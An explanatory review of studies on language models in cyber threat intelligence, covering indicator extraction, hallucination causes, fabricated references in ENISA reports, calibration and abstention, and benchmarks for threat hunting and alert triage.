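Pulling indicators of compromise (IoCs) out of a report should be easier than writing the report. In *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, the security company SentinelOne tested five newer models on this task, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The test set had 343 IoCs and 1,859 labels describing them. One label records whether a domain belongs to the attackers or is a legitimate website they hacked. Defenders can simply block the attackers' own domain, but blocking a hacked website would also cut off its ordinary visitors.

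The models averaged 3.3 minutes per report, compared with 41 minutes for human analysts, but they made mistakes and left things out. Some models missed indicators in dense tables, for example where one row listed several hashes of the same file without clear headings. The system also reads only text, so it misses commands and code shown in screenshots, whichever model it uses.

SentinelOne scored the labels only for indicators the model found. This is a reasonable way to test labelling, but it can hide omissions. A model that found the 50 easiest indicators out of 100 and labelled them perfectly would score 100%.

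Some labels have no single right answer. If a report lists an IP address without explanation, one expert might infer from the rest of the text that the attackers used it to control their malware, while a stricter expert would leave the label blank. SentinelOne accepted either answer in such cases.

The models could also leave a label blank. This allows two kinds of error: leaving a label blank when the report contains the answer, and filling it in when the report doesn't. A team can make one kind less common, but the other more common, by changing how much evidence the prompt requires.

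SentinelOne also had the models reconstruct each attack as a sequence of steps, and gave each sequence a "Correctness Score". The score depends partly on whether the sequence is free of loops and whether every technique number exists in ATT&CK. It doesn't measure whether the report describes those techniques, so a well-formed sequence for the wrong attack could get a perfect score.

In the SANS paper *Trust But Verify*, Nicholas Peterson (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini convert threat data into STIX. Every file was valid STIX, but both models often omitted or garbled hashes. A defender who searches for a hash with one wrong character will miss the malware even if it is present.

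Tired analysts are unlikely to compare hashes character by character. *Benchmarking Free-Tier Large Language Models as Cognitive Aids* (2026), a later SANS paper on using free models to make use of written threat reports, cites a survey in which 44% of security practitioners reported severe stress and burnout. Hashes and IP addresses have fixed formats, and SentinelOne notes that ordinary pattern-matching software extracts them accurately. It would be safer to let such software copy the indicators and use the model only to judge which of them belong to the attack.

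### Why models get the facts wrong

Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, argue that models hallucinate mainly because the material they have to work with is scattered, contradictory and quickly out of date. They tested general models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, as well as models specialised in security, and traced the failures to three causes.

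The first is spurious correlation, where a model treats things that appear together as connected. For example, Microsoft's monthly security bulletin lists many unrelated vulnerabilities. When a threat report cited one of them, PrintNightmare, GPT-5 concluded that the attackers had also exploited all the others in the same bulletin.

Models also make errors when sources contradict each other. After a group called Hafnium attacked Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021, some advisories said that installing the patch solved the problem, while others warned that the attackers' backdoors could remain on patched servers. A system based on the Qwen model gave false reassurance about the patch. This kind of error is hard to catch because someone who checked the answer against a more optimistic advisory would find that it matched.

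The third cause is poor generalisation, where a model's predictions about a new attack follow the pattern of old ones. In 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. A model predicted the effects of a typical ransomware attack with a single victim, but did not predict that the damage would spread from suppliers such as the payroll company Zellis to customers such as the BBC.

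Meng, Tang and colleagues found spurious correlations in 20% of cases for general models and 12% for specialised ones, contradictory knowledge in 36% and 26%, and poor generalisation in 34% and 31%. The shares overlap because a case can have several causes. Extra training on security data seems to help least with new threats, since the training data can't contain them.

These percentages are rough. For tasks without a clear right answer, the researchers identified failures mainly by comparing the model's text with a reference text, so a good answer in different words could count as a failure. They checked fewer than 1.5% of the cases by hand at this stage. Four language models then voted on the causes, and people reviewed the few cases where the votes were inconsistent. The resulting percentages are very close to those from human annotators, but the two methods may still disagree about individual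 cases. The failures also include poor forecasts and bad advice, so the percentages are not hallucination rates.

### ENISA's footnotes

Invented facts have also reached official publications. heise online reports that two ENISA reports, published in October and November 2025, cited numerous sources that didn't exist. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious because many passages seemed inconclusive, then found that links in the footnotes didn't work. According to the magazine *Der Spiegel*, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were wrong.

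Some of these dead links showed signs of having been invented by a language model, though links can also stop working for innocent reasons, such as a website's reorganisation. One pointed to a supposed Microsoft page about a Russian group and had APT29 in its address, but Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. A model that had seen many such addresses could easily have produced a plausible one using the group's more common name.

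ENISA admitted the reference errors to *Der Spiegel* and took responsibility for them. It said that human errors had occurred and that AI had been used for "minor editorial revisions", but it didn't explain how light editing could create new sources. Someone may have asked a model to tidy the footnotes, and it rewrote the addresses.

The October report appears to be the agency's annual overview of threats to the EU, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) lists two changes made after publication, in December 2025 and January 2026. Both entries read "References edited" and give no reason.

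The overview draws mainly on public sources, and readers need correct references to check its statements, even though a wrong footnote doesn't make a statement false. For example, Boutemeur and colleagues state that AI-supported phishing campaigns "reportedly" made up more than 80% of social engineering worldwide by early 2025. To find out who counted this and what they counted as AI-supported, readers need the original source. Other reports are likely to repeat such figures because an EU agency published them.

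The researchers looked at these reports because something seemed wrong, so the case can't show how common invented references are. The error was easy to prevent, though. "All it would have taken was one click," said Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers.

### What checking has fixed

The easiest way to check IoCs is to have a program confirm that every indicator in the draft also appears in the source. This would catch garbled hashes and invented addresses, but not the commit ID, which was in the article and looks exactly like a common type of file hash. Someone has to read the passage where the string appears to catch that mistake.

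Microsoft's system also compares details with outside databases such as VirusTotal. Chen and colleagues write that it raised the precision of indicators of compromise (IoCs) by 26 percentage points, but their detailed results show gains of only 2 to 5 points. GPT-4o's precision rose 2.6 points, from 82.4% to 85.0%, so the 26 may be a misplaced decimal point. The extraction also took GPT-4o about four times as long.

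One reason for the small gain may be that a database helps least with new threats. If VirusTotal has no record of a hash, the string could be a commit ID or the hash of a malicious file that nobody has submitted yet. A system that deleted every unknown hash would therefore remove some of the indicators most valuable to defenders.

Microsoft's system made the ATT&CK techniques listed in reports slightly more accurate, but it also left more techniques out. With o3-mini, precision rose from 35% to 42% while recall fell from 18% to 16%. Cheng and colleagues' narrower check of each technique had a much larger effect. Microsoft's system improved the profiles of threat actors more. The accuracy score for GPT-4o's text rose from 1.5 to 2.7 out of 5, which is a big improvement on a very poor draft, but the profiles were still not good.

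A model's draft sometimes includes facts that an analyst missed. One of Microsoft's experts had read several articles about attacks on MikroTik routers without noticing that many of the devices came with an administrator account that had a blank password. The system's draft mentioned these accounts, which the attackers had exploited.

Meng, Tang and colleagues tested two kinds of remedy for the causes they had identified. One improves the evidence before the model sees it, for example by putting recent reports first, grouping passages that agree and removing names that a source mentions only in passing. The other gives the model stricter rules, such as to support every claim with a quoted passage and to say when the evidence is insufficient. The table shows how often four problems occurred in general models.

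| Problem | No remedy | Better evidence | Stricter rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting reports | 25.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| Outdated information | 17.5% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
| Unrelated things mentioned together | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| New kinds of attack | 22.3% | 19.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |

Better evidence helps most when sources conflict or are out of date. It helps little with new kinds of attack, presumably because little evidence exists, and the stricter rules work better for those. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers designed the remedies for the same failures they measured. Several of the rules also require the model to abstain when the evidence is weak. If abstentions don't count as failures, part of the improvement comes from answering less often. Abstaining may be right, but an analyst still has to find the missing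 answer.

The researchers also tried changing details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a report's date or the victim's industry. If the model's answer then changes to a different threat actor, its first answer probably wasn't based on the attackers' behaviour. Combining the answers to several altered versions improved results on every task, but often only slightly. For example, GPT-5's accuracy at identifying threat actors rose by two percentage points.

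Requiring a source for every claim helps only if someone checks the source. A program can test whether a link opens and whether a quoted sentence appears on the page. These checks would have exposed many of ENISA's wrong footnotes before publication. Judging whether the sentence supports the claim, and whether a newer report contradicts it, is harder to automate.

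## Does a model's confidence show when it is wrong?

Analysts rarely have time to check every claim in a model's draft, so it would help to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. Researchers can compare a model's answers with an answer key, but there is no answer key for a report on a new attack. Automated systems therefore often rely on the model's confidence. A system might accept a threat actor's name at 95% confidence but send it to an analyst at 40%. If the model is overconfident, wrong names enter the team's records without review. An underconfident model may cause the system to discard a report of a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, leaving it unpatched.

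Developers can measure a language model's confidence using the probability it calculates for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives a probability for the whole answer. Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question several times and count how often they get the same answer.

### Scoring a model's confidence

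Suppose a model names the threat actor in ten reports. These invented numbers show how confident it was and how often it was right:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 40 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap in each group and weight it by the group's size:

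ECE = 5/10 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 5/10 × |0.6 − 0.2| = 0.25

The Brier score looks at each answer separately. It takes the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it and averages the results:

Brier = [4 × (0.9 − 1)² + 1 × (0.9 − 0)² + 1 × (0.6 − 1)² + 4 × (0.6 − 0)²] ÷ 10 = 0.245

Zero is the best possible result on both measures, but a low ECE doesn't mean the confidence is useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get a perfect ECE by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. In the example, the model would give all ten answers 50% confidence, which wouldn't help an analyst decide which to check. The Brier score would be 0.25, almost the same as before.

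The original model's confidence is more useful despite its worse ECE, because an analyst could check the 60% group first and find four of the five errors. A third measure, AUROC, measures this difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The original model's AUROC is 0.80, while constant confidence gives 0.50, no better than chance.

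### Three models on 350 threat reports

The best-known test of model confidence on threat intelligence tasks is in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025). It gave three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, 350 reports on attack campaigns by known groups. The reports averaged 3,009 words, while several earlier studies with impressive results had used single sentences or short paragraphs.

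The models had to extract the threat actor, the campaign's starting date, the CVEs the attackers exploited and the attack vector (how the attackers got in). The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 70% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The table shows the range of F1 scores across the three models and the calibration error for GPT-4o, the only one whose token probabilities the researchers could see.

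| Information | F1, plain prompt | F1, fine-tuned | GPT-4o's ECE, plain prompt | GPT-4o's ECE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | 0.87–0.89 | 0.68–0.80 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Campaign (actor and date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| CVEs | 0.76–0.80 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Attack vector | 0.62–0.74 | 0.67–0.87 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Whether the models are reliable enough depends on the use. With a plain prompt, they named the wrong actor in about one report in eight or nine, which is too often for a system that acts without human review. But they found 87% to 90% of the CVEs, which could save an analyst a lot of reading. Mezzi and colleagues compared the models only with an answer key, so the results don't show whether a hurried analyst would do better.

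In a separate test, the models got only a group's name and description and had to supply other facts from memory. They did very badly at naming the CVEs each group had exploited, with F1 scores of 0.08 to 0.19. Gemini and Mistral got the type of group, such as criminal or state-backed, right in only 2% of cases. A few examples in the prompt raised Gemini's score to 54%, so it had probably misunderstood which labels to use. These results are a good reason not to use a model as a reference book without giving it sources, but they are weak evidence of how well a model works when it is given the report.

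The evidence that fine-tuning makes models worse is weaker than it looks. The fine-tuned GPT-4o and Mistral have identical scores on every item in both tests. This is very unlikely for models from different companies, so one set may have been copied by mistake. Gemini's results were mixed, and its F1 for attack vectors rose from 0.71 to 0.87 after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning helped a lot in another threat intelligence task, rating events as high, medium or low threats. *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2025) found that models tended to rate threats too high before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised their macro F1 by 20 to 35 points, although the best score was still only 0.57. Models improved when trained on equal numbers of high, medium and low threats, but those trained on the full collection, which was mostly low threats, answered "low" more than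 90% of the time.

Neither ECE nor the Brier score shows whether confidence is too high or too low, so these scores alone don't establish Mezzi and colleagues' claim that the models are overconfident. GPT-4o named the right actor in 87% of reports, so its average confidence could have exceeded its accuracy by at most 13 points, yet its ECE was 16 points. Either it was underconfident about some answers or it was less accurate in the run used to measure calibration.

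The attack-vector results are also odd. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.46, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A score that bad requires many confident mistakes, which should have pushed the ECE well above the reported 0.13. The researchers may have calculated the two measures on different sets of answers.

### The same question ten times

A model can also be unreliable because its answers change between runs. If one run says that attackers exploited one CVE and the next names another, a team doesn't know which to patch first. Mezzi and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, with settings that minimize randomness, and calculated a range for the average score. For extraction, the range was at most 0.02 wide in all but one case, where it was 0.03. For facts from memory, it was up to 0.06 wide. They report ranges only for prompts with examples and for fine-tuned models, not for the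 plain prompt.

Individual runs probably varied more than this, because an average of ten runs varies less than a single run. If the researchers drew ten scores for each resampled average, a range of 0.02 implies that the best and worst runs were typically about 0.06 apart. GPT-4o's score on campaigns, with examples in the prompt, also suggests wider variation. It was 0.72 in the main test, above the range of 0.69 to 0.70 given for the ten runs.

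A model's score can stay the same while its individual answers change. Suppose a model names the right actor in 87 of 100 reports on Monday and again on Tuesday. If the 13 errors are in entirely different reports each day, 26 answers have changed between right and wrong. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) found this effect in a test of everyday physical reasoning, where changing only the seed, the number that starts the random choices, altered about 12% of the answers but barely moved the average score. The test used a diffusion language model, a less common type, so the 12% may not apply to the models analysts use. Mezzi and colleagues don't report how many individual answers changed, though that would matter more to an analyst than the average.

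*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that commercial models could give different outputs even with the same seed and the randomness setting at zero, though the effect on accuracy was modest.

Some scoring rules hide inconsistency or even reward it. *AURA*, the attribution system, counts a case as solved if any of three attempts names the right actor. Under this rule, a system that is right 40% of the time, independently on each attempt, would score 78% (1 − 0.6³), but an analyst who asks it once would get the wrong name 60% of the time. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends that security benchmarks report the worst results and the spread between runs as well as the average.

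Small changes to a test's settings can affect a model's score far more than chance does. In one benchmark that Berriche and colleagues examined, the software cut off each response at the first line break, often before Qwen3.6 had given its answer. Fixing the setting raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. Mezzi and colleagues couldn't have detected this kind of problem from their ten runs because every run used the same settings.

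### Do longer reports lead to more mistakes?

Mezzi and colleagues argue that models do worse on longer reports, but they never compared the short and long reports in their own collection. They rely on one example, in which a model handled a paragraph well and the full report badly, and on comparisons with other papers that used different models and tasks.

Della Penna, Natella and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *CTI-HAL*. They asked Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to find ATT&CK techniques in reports of about 400 to 2,000 words, and its F1 was 61.0%. Its F1 was 76.6% on the reports of up to about 800 words, so it must have been below 61% on the longer ones. The model scored about the same, 78.8%, on a company's commercial threat feeds, which are also short. Longer reports may also describe more complicated attacks, so length may not be the only cause.

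Length seems to be a problem for code as well. In *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), models looked for indicators of compromise in malicious scripts. As scripts got longer, the models generally found fewer of the indicators that ordinary pattern-matching had missed, and they tended to fail to give a usable response more often. One model nearly always gave a usable response but still missed more indicators in long scripts, so an answer that looks complete may still leave some out.

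Models can perform better when their input has less clutter. Wang and colleagues gave models the same events as JSON, a data format full of brackets and quotation marks, and as more compact plain text. Every model had a higher macro F1 with the plain text.

These results are compatible with Haque and colleagues' finding that long reports contribute most when analysts combine several reports on the same campaign. A long report describes more techniques, so a model can find more of them in total even if it misses a larger share.

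### Newer models are still overconfident

*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested three much newer models on the same reports: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. The models gave their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Their ECE ranged from 0.53 to 0.94, depending on the model and the kind of information, compared with 0.13 to 0.28 for GPT-4o with a plain prompt.

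The two studies measured confidence differently, so their results don't show that calibration has got worse since GPT-4o. Mezzi and colleagues used token probabilities. Qian couldn't get these from the services that ran the models, and used the models' stated confidence instead. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared both measures on the same answers and found that the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29 to 0.58 higher for stated confidence.

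Qian also scored the answers more strictly. The answer key lists only the main actors, CVEs and techniques in each campaign, and every extra one a model named counted as an error. GLM listed about 15 CVEs per report, while the key had at most two. Qian estimates that 66% of the errors were things the report mentioned only as background, such as a CVE from an earlier attack. Another 20% were relevant to the attack but missing from the key, and only 1.2% had no support in the report. Two language models made these judgements and a third settled disagreements, so the percentages are less certain than human experts' labels would be.

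The true calibration error is probably lower than the published figures, because a model that is confident about a relevant fact missing from the answer key isn't overconfident. The error is still unlikely to be small. The two cheaper models gave more than 97% of their answers a confidence of 80 or higher, and most of their errors were background mentions, such as a CVE from an earlier attack, which are wrong answers for a team asking about the current attack.

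Asking each question five times and counting how often the same answer appeared gave a better-calibrated measure of confidence. For CVEs, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the two cheaper models from at least 0.84 to between 0.16 and 0.21. Agreement also helped to decide what to check first. In a simulation, checking only the 20% of CVEs with the highest agreement found 96% of the correct ones.

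Agreement was a less reliable guide for actor names. In one ranking, 11 of the first 13 names were wrong, although the top 30% were more accurate than average. A model can misread a report the same way every time, so agreement shows only that its reading is consistent. Qian concludes that confidence can rank answers but does not verify them. When Qian added a single false sentence to a report, the models often accepted it with high confidence.

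*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq and Rahman, 2026) also found widespread overconfidence when models judged the security of code they had written. A method that improved calibration on simple benchmarks worked less well in realistic software projects.

Models are well calibrated on some other tasks. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) measured stated confidence on 99 trivia questions and found an expected calibration error of 0.03 for a DeepSeek model and 0.05 for Claude Sonnet. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) found calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points when GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted how often AI agents would succeed on security benchmarks. Part of the difference could be that a threat report may mention a dozen plausible answers, while a trivia question has only one. A security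 team therefore can't assume that a model that is well calibrated on general questions will also be well calibrated on threat reports.

### Deciding when not to answer

Good calibration would let a model decline to answer when the risk of a harmful mistake is too high. Suppose a right attribution earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and declining to answer scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − 9 × (1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 90%. If a model's stated confidence is 95% but it is right only 60% of the time, it will answer and lose an average of three points per answer.

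Models have some information about when they are likely to be wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested GPT-4o on general multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence, based on token probabilities, predicted both which questions it got wrong and which it declined when it had the option. AthenaBench's attribution test does not give models the option to decline.

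Developers can also build abstention into the system around the model. In *When to Trust the Map*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to match vulnerabilities in cars to attacker techniques in a catalogue similar to ATT&CK. The model answered each question five times and separately rated how well the vulnerability's description supported each answer. A simple statistical model, trained on 62 labelled CVEs, then combined the results into a single confidence score. The table shows how the system sorted 185 candidate answers for 58 other CVEs in its most cautious setting.

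| Decision | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Accept automatically | 49 | 43 (88%) |
| Send to an analyst | 129 | 30 (23%) |
| Hold for more evidence | 7 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.057, so good calibration is possible in a security task. Removing the evidence check barely changed the ECE (0.059), but it lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.71, so the system became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

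Because the sample is small, the true accuracy of the accepted answers could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 96%. The system never proposed 25 of the 98 correct answers. Such omissions have no confidence score, so even perfectly calibrated scores can't alert an analyst to them. Heo and colleagues haven't yet tested whether analysts make better decisions with these scores.

*RuleForge* (2026) describes a system that writes rules for detecting attacks on websites and uses a model's confidence as one of four checks on each rule. On 100 examples, the confidence score had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.75, so it was informative but far from sufficient. Each rule must also pass artificial tests, a check against real web traffic and a human review.

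A threshold that works on one collection of reports may fail on another. When Qian tried the two cheaper models on reports from 2022 to 2025, agreement between repeated answers still helped to rank the answers, but the thresholds needed adjusting. A team should therefore set its thresholds using a sample of its own recent reports that an analyst has checked.

For automatic actions such as blocking an address, outside evidence can replace the model's confidence. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) describes a system that allows automatic action only on findings with enough outside corroboration. Only 48 of its 489 findings qualified. Of those, 34 were file hashes in MalwareBazaar, the public malware database that the test files came from, so the share of findings that qualify would probably be lower for new malware.

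## Do models hold up when they work from raw logs?

Logs contain nearly everything that happened, most of it harmless, rather than only what the writer of a published report chose to keep. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 16.4 million log records for 56 intrusions based on published reports. Less than 0.07% of the records belong to the attacks.

When so few records come from an attack, even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 70 of 100,000 records come from an attack, and a tool flags all 70 but also 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 999 false alarms, so its precision is only 6.5%.

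A single record also proves little. One may show that process 4312 created a file, while another gives the name of the program with that number. In APTInvestBench, 70% of the attackers' actions take at least two records to establish. A model that starts from logs has to find and connect these records.

### Indicators and techniques from malware

Vasan and colleagues ran pilot studies of four steps between raw evidence and shared intelligence, using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM 5.2. For the first two steps, they ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. Each sandbox report lists thousands of events involving files, the Windows registry and network connections, without marking which ones matter. Two analysts labelled the malicious events. The researchers tuned their prompts on four reports and tested the models on the other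 45.

The models first had to find the 1,472 indicators of compromise in the 45 reports. The table compares the models with two fixed rules. The F1 scores are calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Indicators found | Wrong answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List everything in the report | 1,472 | 15,019 | 9% | 100% | 0.16 |
| List what the malware created or changed | 1,472 | 2,115 | 41% | 100% | 0.58 |
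| Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 | 78% | 25% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 | 71% | 25% | 0.37 |
| GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 | 51% | 31% | 0.39 |

The models were much better than the rules at leaving out harmless items, but they missed at least two-thirds of the indicators. The second rule had a higher F1 score than all three models. Vasan and colleagues care more about precision because a false indicator affects every organisation that receives it. An analyst investigating a single break-in might prefer the rule, which leaves about 80 items per report to check and misses no indicators.

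The low recall probably overstates what defenders would lose. Many indicators are nearly identical file paths from one behaviour, so a model that reports one path out of twenty gets little credit even if that path would be enough to detect the malware. The researchers also counted an answer only if it appeared in at least two of three runs. Still, the models tended to pick items that looked suspicious and overlook ordinary-looking ones, such as files the malware had changed inside a legitimate program's folder.

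The models did better at naming ATT&CK techniques from the same reports. Opus 4.8 found 227 of the 254 labelled techniques and gave 161 wrong answers. GLM 5.2 gave fewer answers, with 186 right and 74 wrong, and GPT-5.5 fell in between. All three had an F1 of 0.71 or 0.72, compared with 0.16 for Sigma, a public library of detection rules. Sigma was at a disadvantage because its rules are written for Windows event logs, and the researchers had to convert the sandbox reports into that form.

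Recall was far higher for techniques than for indicators, probably because one clear event is enough to identify a technique, while a list of indicators has to include every file and address. A lack of ATT&CK knowledge was not the models' main problem. For ten techniques, every model missed the technique in some reports that showed it and named it in others that didn't. All three models missed Masquerading (T1036), which the analysts had found in 21 reports.

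A sandbox report also lacks the everyday employee activity found in a company's logs, which makes it easier to analyze. The researchers left out reports larger than 700 KB because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Each model had to do the whole job in a single reading, without running searches or returning to a suspicious event.

### Removing the victim's details and writing STIX

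The last two pilot studies start from written findings instead of raw evidence. Vasan and colleagues replayed five real campaigns on a test network, following articles from The DFIR Report. The articles leave out the victims' identities, so the researchers inserted an invented victim's names, email addresses, machine names and internal network addresses. They set aside one article for tuning. The other four contained 92 identifying details for the models to remove.

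The researchers used two prompts. One put the victim's privacy first, and the other put the report's usefulness first.

| Model | Priority | Identifying details missed | Harmless details removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Privacy | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Privacy | 1 | 50 |
| GLM 5.2 | Privacy | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Usefulness | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | Usefulness | 10 | 21 |
| GLM 5.2 | Usefulness | 3 | 12 |

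Opus 4.8 came close to a perfect result when privacy was the priority, so a model can protect the victim without ruining the report. But the test covered only four articles from one website, and a single missed name can expose a real company. Some choices also have no right answer. For example, an internal address may reveal how the victim's network is organised and also show the route the attackers took through it, so an organisation has to decide in advance whether hiding the network's layout matters more than showing the route.

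Open-weight models such as GLM 5.2 have an advantage in this task, because sending an unredacted report to an outside company discloses the details the organisation wants to hide.

In the STIX test, the models received a list of findings about each of the four intrusions and had to write them into a file. Every file was valid and contained every technique and indicator, a better result than in the earlier SANS test, where ChatGPT and Gemini garbled hashes. Each model also correctly classified 19 of 21 programs as malware or legitimate tools that the attackers had misused.

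The models did worse at linking the findings, such as matching a hash to its program. GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 both included all 38 correct links but added 29 and 35 wrong ones, respectively. Opus 4.8 included 34 correct links and added 14 wrong ones. A format checker would accept all of these files, so an analyst has to check the links.

### Hunting without hints

Threat hunting is the search for attackers that no alert has revealed. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests models on this task using recordings of 106 real attack procedures, with the times and names changed. In each hunt, a model gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, searches it with queries and must submit the exact time of every malicious event. It can make 50 queries per hunt, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*.

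The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no model found them all in any run. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events under every ATT&CK tactic. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for 5 of the 13 tactics, and the other four models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5) reached it for none.

MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* covers a larger run with 11 models. It reports an average success rate of 46% for Opus 4.6, but also a best score of 4.49%. The 46% appears to be an average across tactics, which can be high even when a model finds few of the events. Suppose an attack leaves 1,000 events under one tactic and 10 under another, and a model finds 20 of the 1,000 and 9 of the 10. Its recall is 2% for the first tactic and 90% for the second, an average of 46%, but it has found only 2.9%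 of all events.

Finding one event is sometimes enough to start an investigation, so a score of 3.8% doesn't mean that the model would overlook 96% of attacks. Cleaning up after an attack, though, requires knowing much more about what happened. The answer key may also contain errors, because Chona and colleagues derived it from Sigma rules. If those rules mark harmless events as malicious, a model loses marks for correctly leaving them out.

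The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells an autonomous SOC. Its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, told MSSP Alert that models need outside support, which he calls a "harness", to keep organisations secure. Simbian has a commercial interest in that conclusion, so independent tests would be valuable.

### Starting from a lead

Models do much better when they have an alert to start from. In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) put 74 kinds of attack into the logs of simulated companies and gave each agent one short alert, which might contain only an employee's email address and the time of a suspicious message. Searches by GPT-5.5 agents returned 89% to 97% of the attack events. Searches by Opus 4.7, which did no better than Opus 4.6 on the Cyber Defense Benchmark, returned about 75%.

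Part of the gap comes from the scoring. In LEGION, an event counts if it appears in the search results, even if the agent ignores it. In the Cyber Defense Benchmark, the model has to recognise the event as malicious and submit its time.

With GPT-5.5, the agents named 82% to 88% of the indicators in their final reports, but roughly a third of the addresses and domains they listed had no part in the attack (precision was 61% to 72%). They still beat fixed playbooks, which run the same searches every time, on recall and on F1 for indicators.

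When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the volume of ordinary activity, the share of attack events the agents found fell only from 91% to 89%. The agents did worse on attacks that looked like ordinary work. In one scenario, employees who were about to resign downloaded large numbers of files they were allowed to access, and the agents found 50% to 66% of the events. No single download was suspicious, so an agent had to notice that the total was unusual for that person. Legion Security, which built the benchmark, is itself a security company.

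In APTInvestBench, agents start from three leads, only one of which comes from the attack. On average, eleven models retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the attackers' actions that the available logs could establish, but their reports cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%. An analyst who read only the report would therefore lack sufficient evidence for many actions even though the agent had retrieved the records.

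Performance varied widely between models. With complete logs, GPT-6 Astra found sufficient evidence for 80.3% of the actions and the open-weight MiniMax-M3 for 59.0%. Searching only for the three leads found it for 16.4%. These results cover ten of the 56 intrusions, but they suggest that the newest models are considerably better at this work than the averages indicate.

The reports also changed when the researchers removed the network logs and kept only the logs from individual computers. Among actions that either set of logs could establish, the share that the reports supported with sufficient citations fell only from 27.5% to 25.9%. But 35.5% of the actions supported before the change were no longer supported, and the reports now supported some others that they hadn't before. If a company keeps different logs from those used in a test, its reports may therefore miss different parts of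 an attack, even if the overall score stays the same.

### Which alerts can a model close?

Alert triage is a narrower task than a full investigation, but if a model wrongly closes an alert, the attack behind it may never be investigated. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests triage with ALERT-BENCH, a set of 1,247 alerts built from four days of recorded activity on a test network. Of these, 225 come from an attack. For each alert, the model searches the surrounding logs and decides whether to close it or pass it to an analyst.

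The researchers tried five common ways of organising the work, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest, in which the model runs up to three searches and then decides, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The four more elaborate methods all missed more. The worst, in which the model writes and answers questions to check its own decision, missed 70.2% and processed more than six times as much text as the simplest.

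Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. In one method, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong name or hour. Asking the model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

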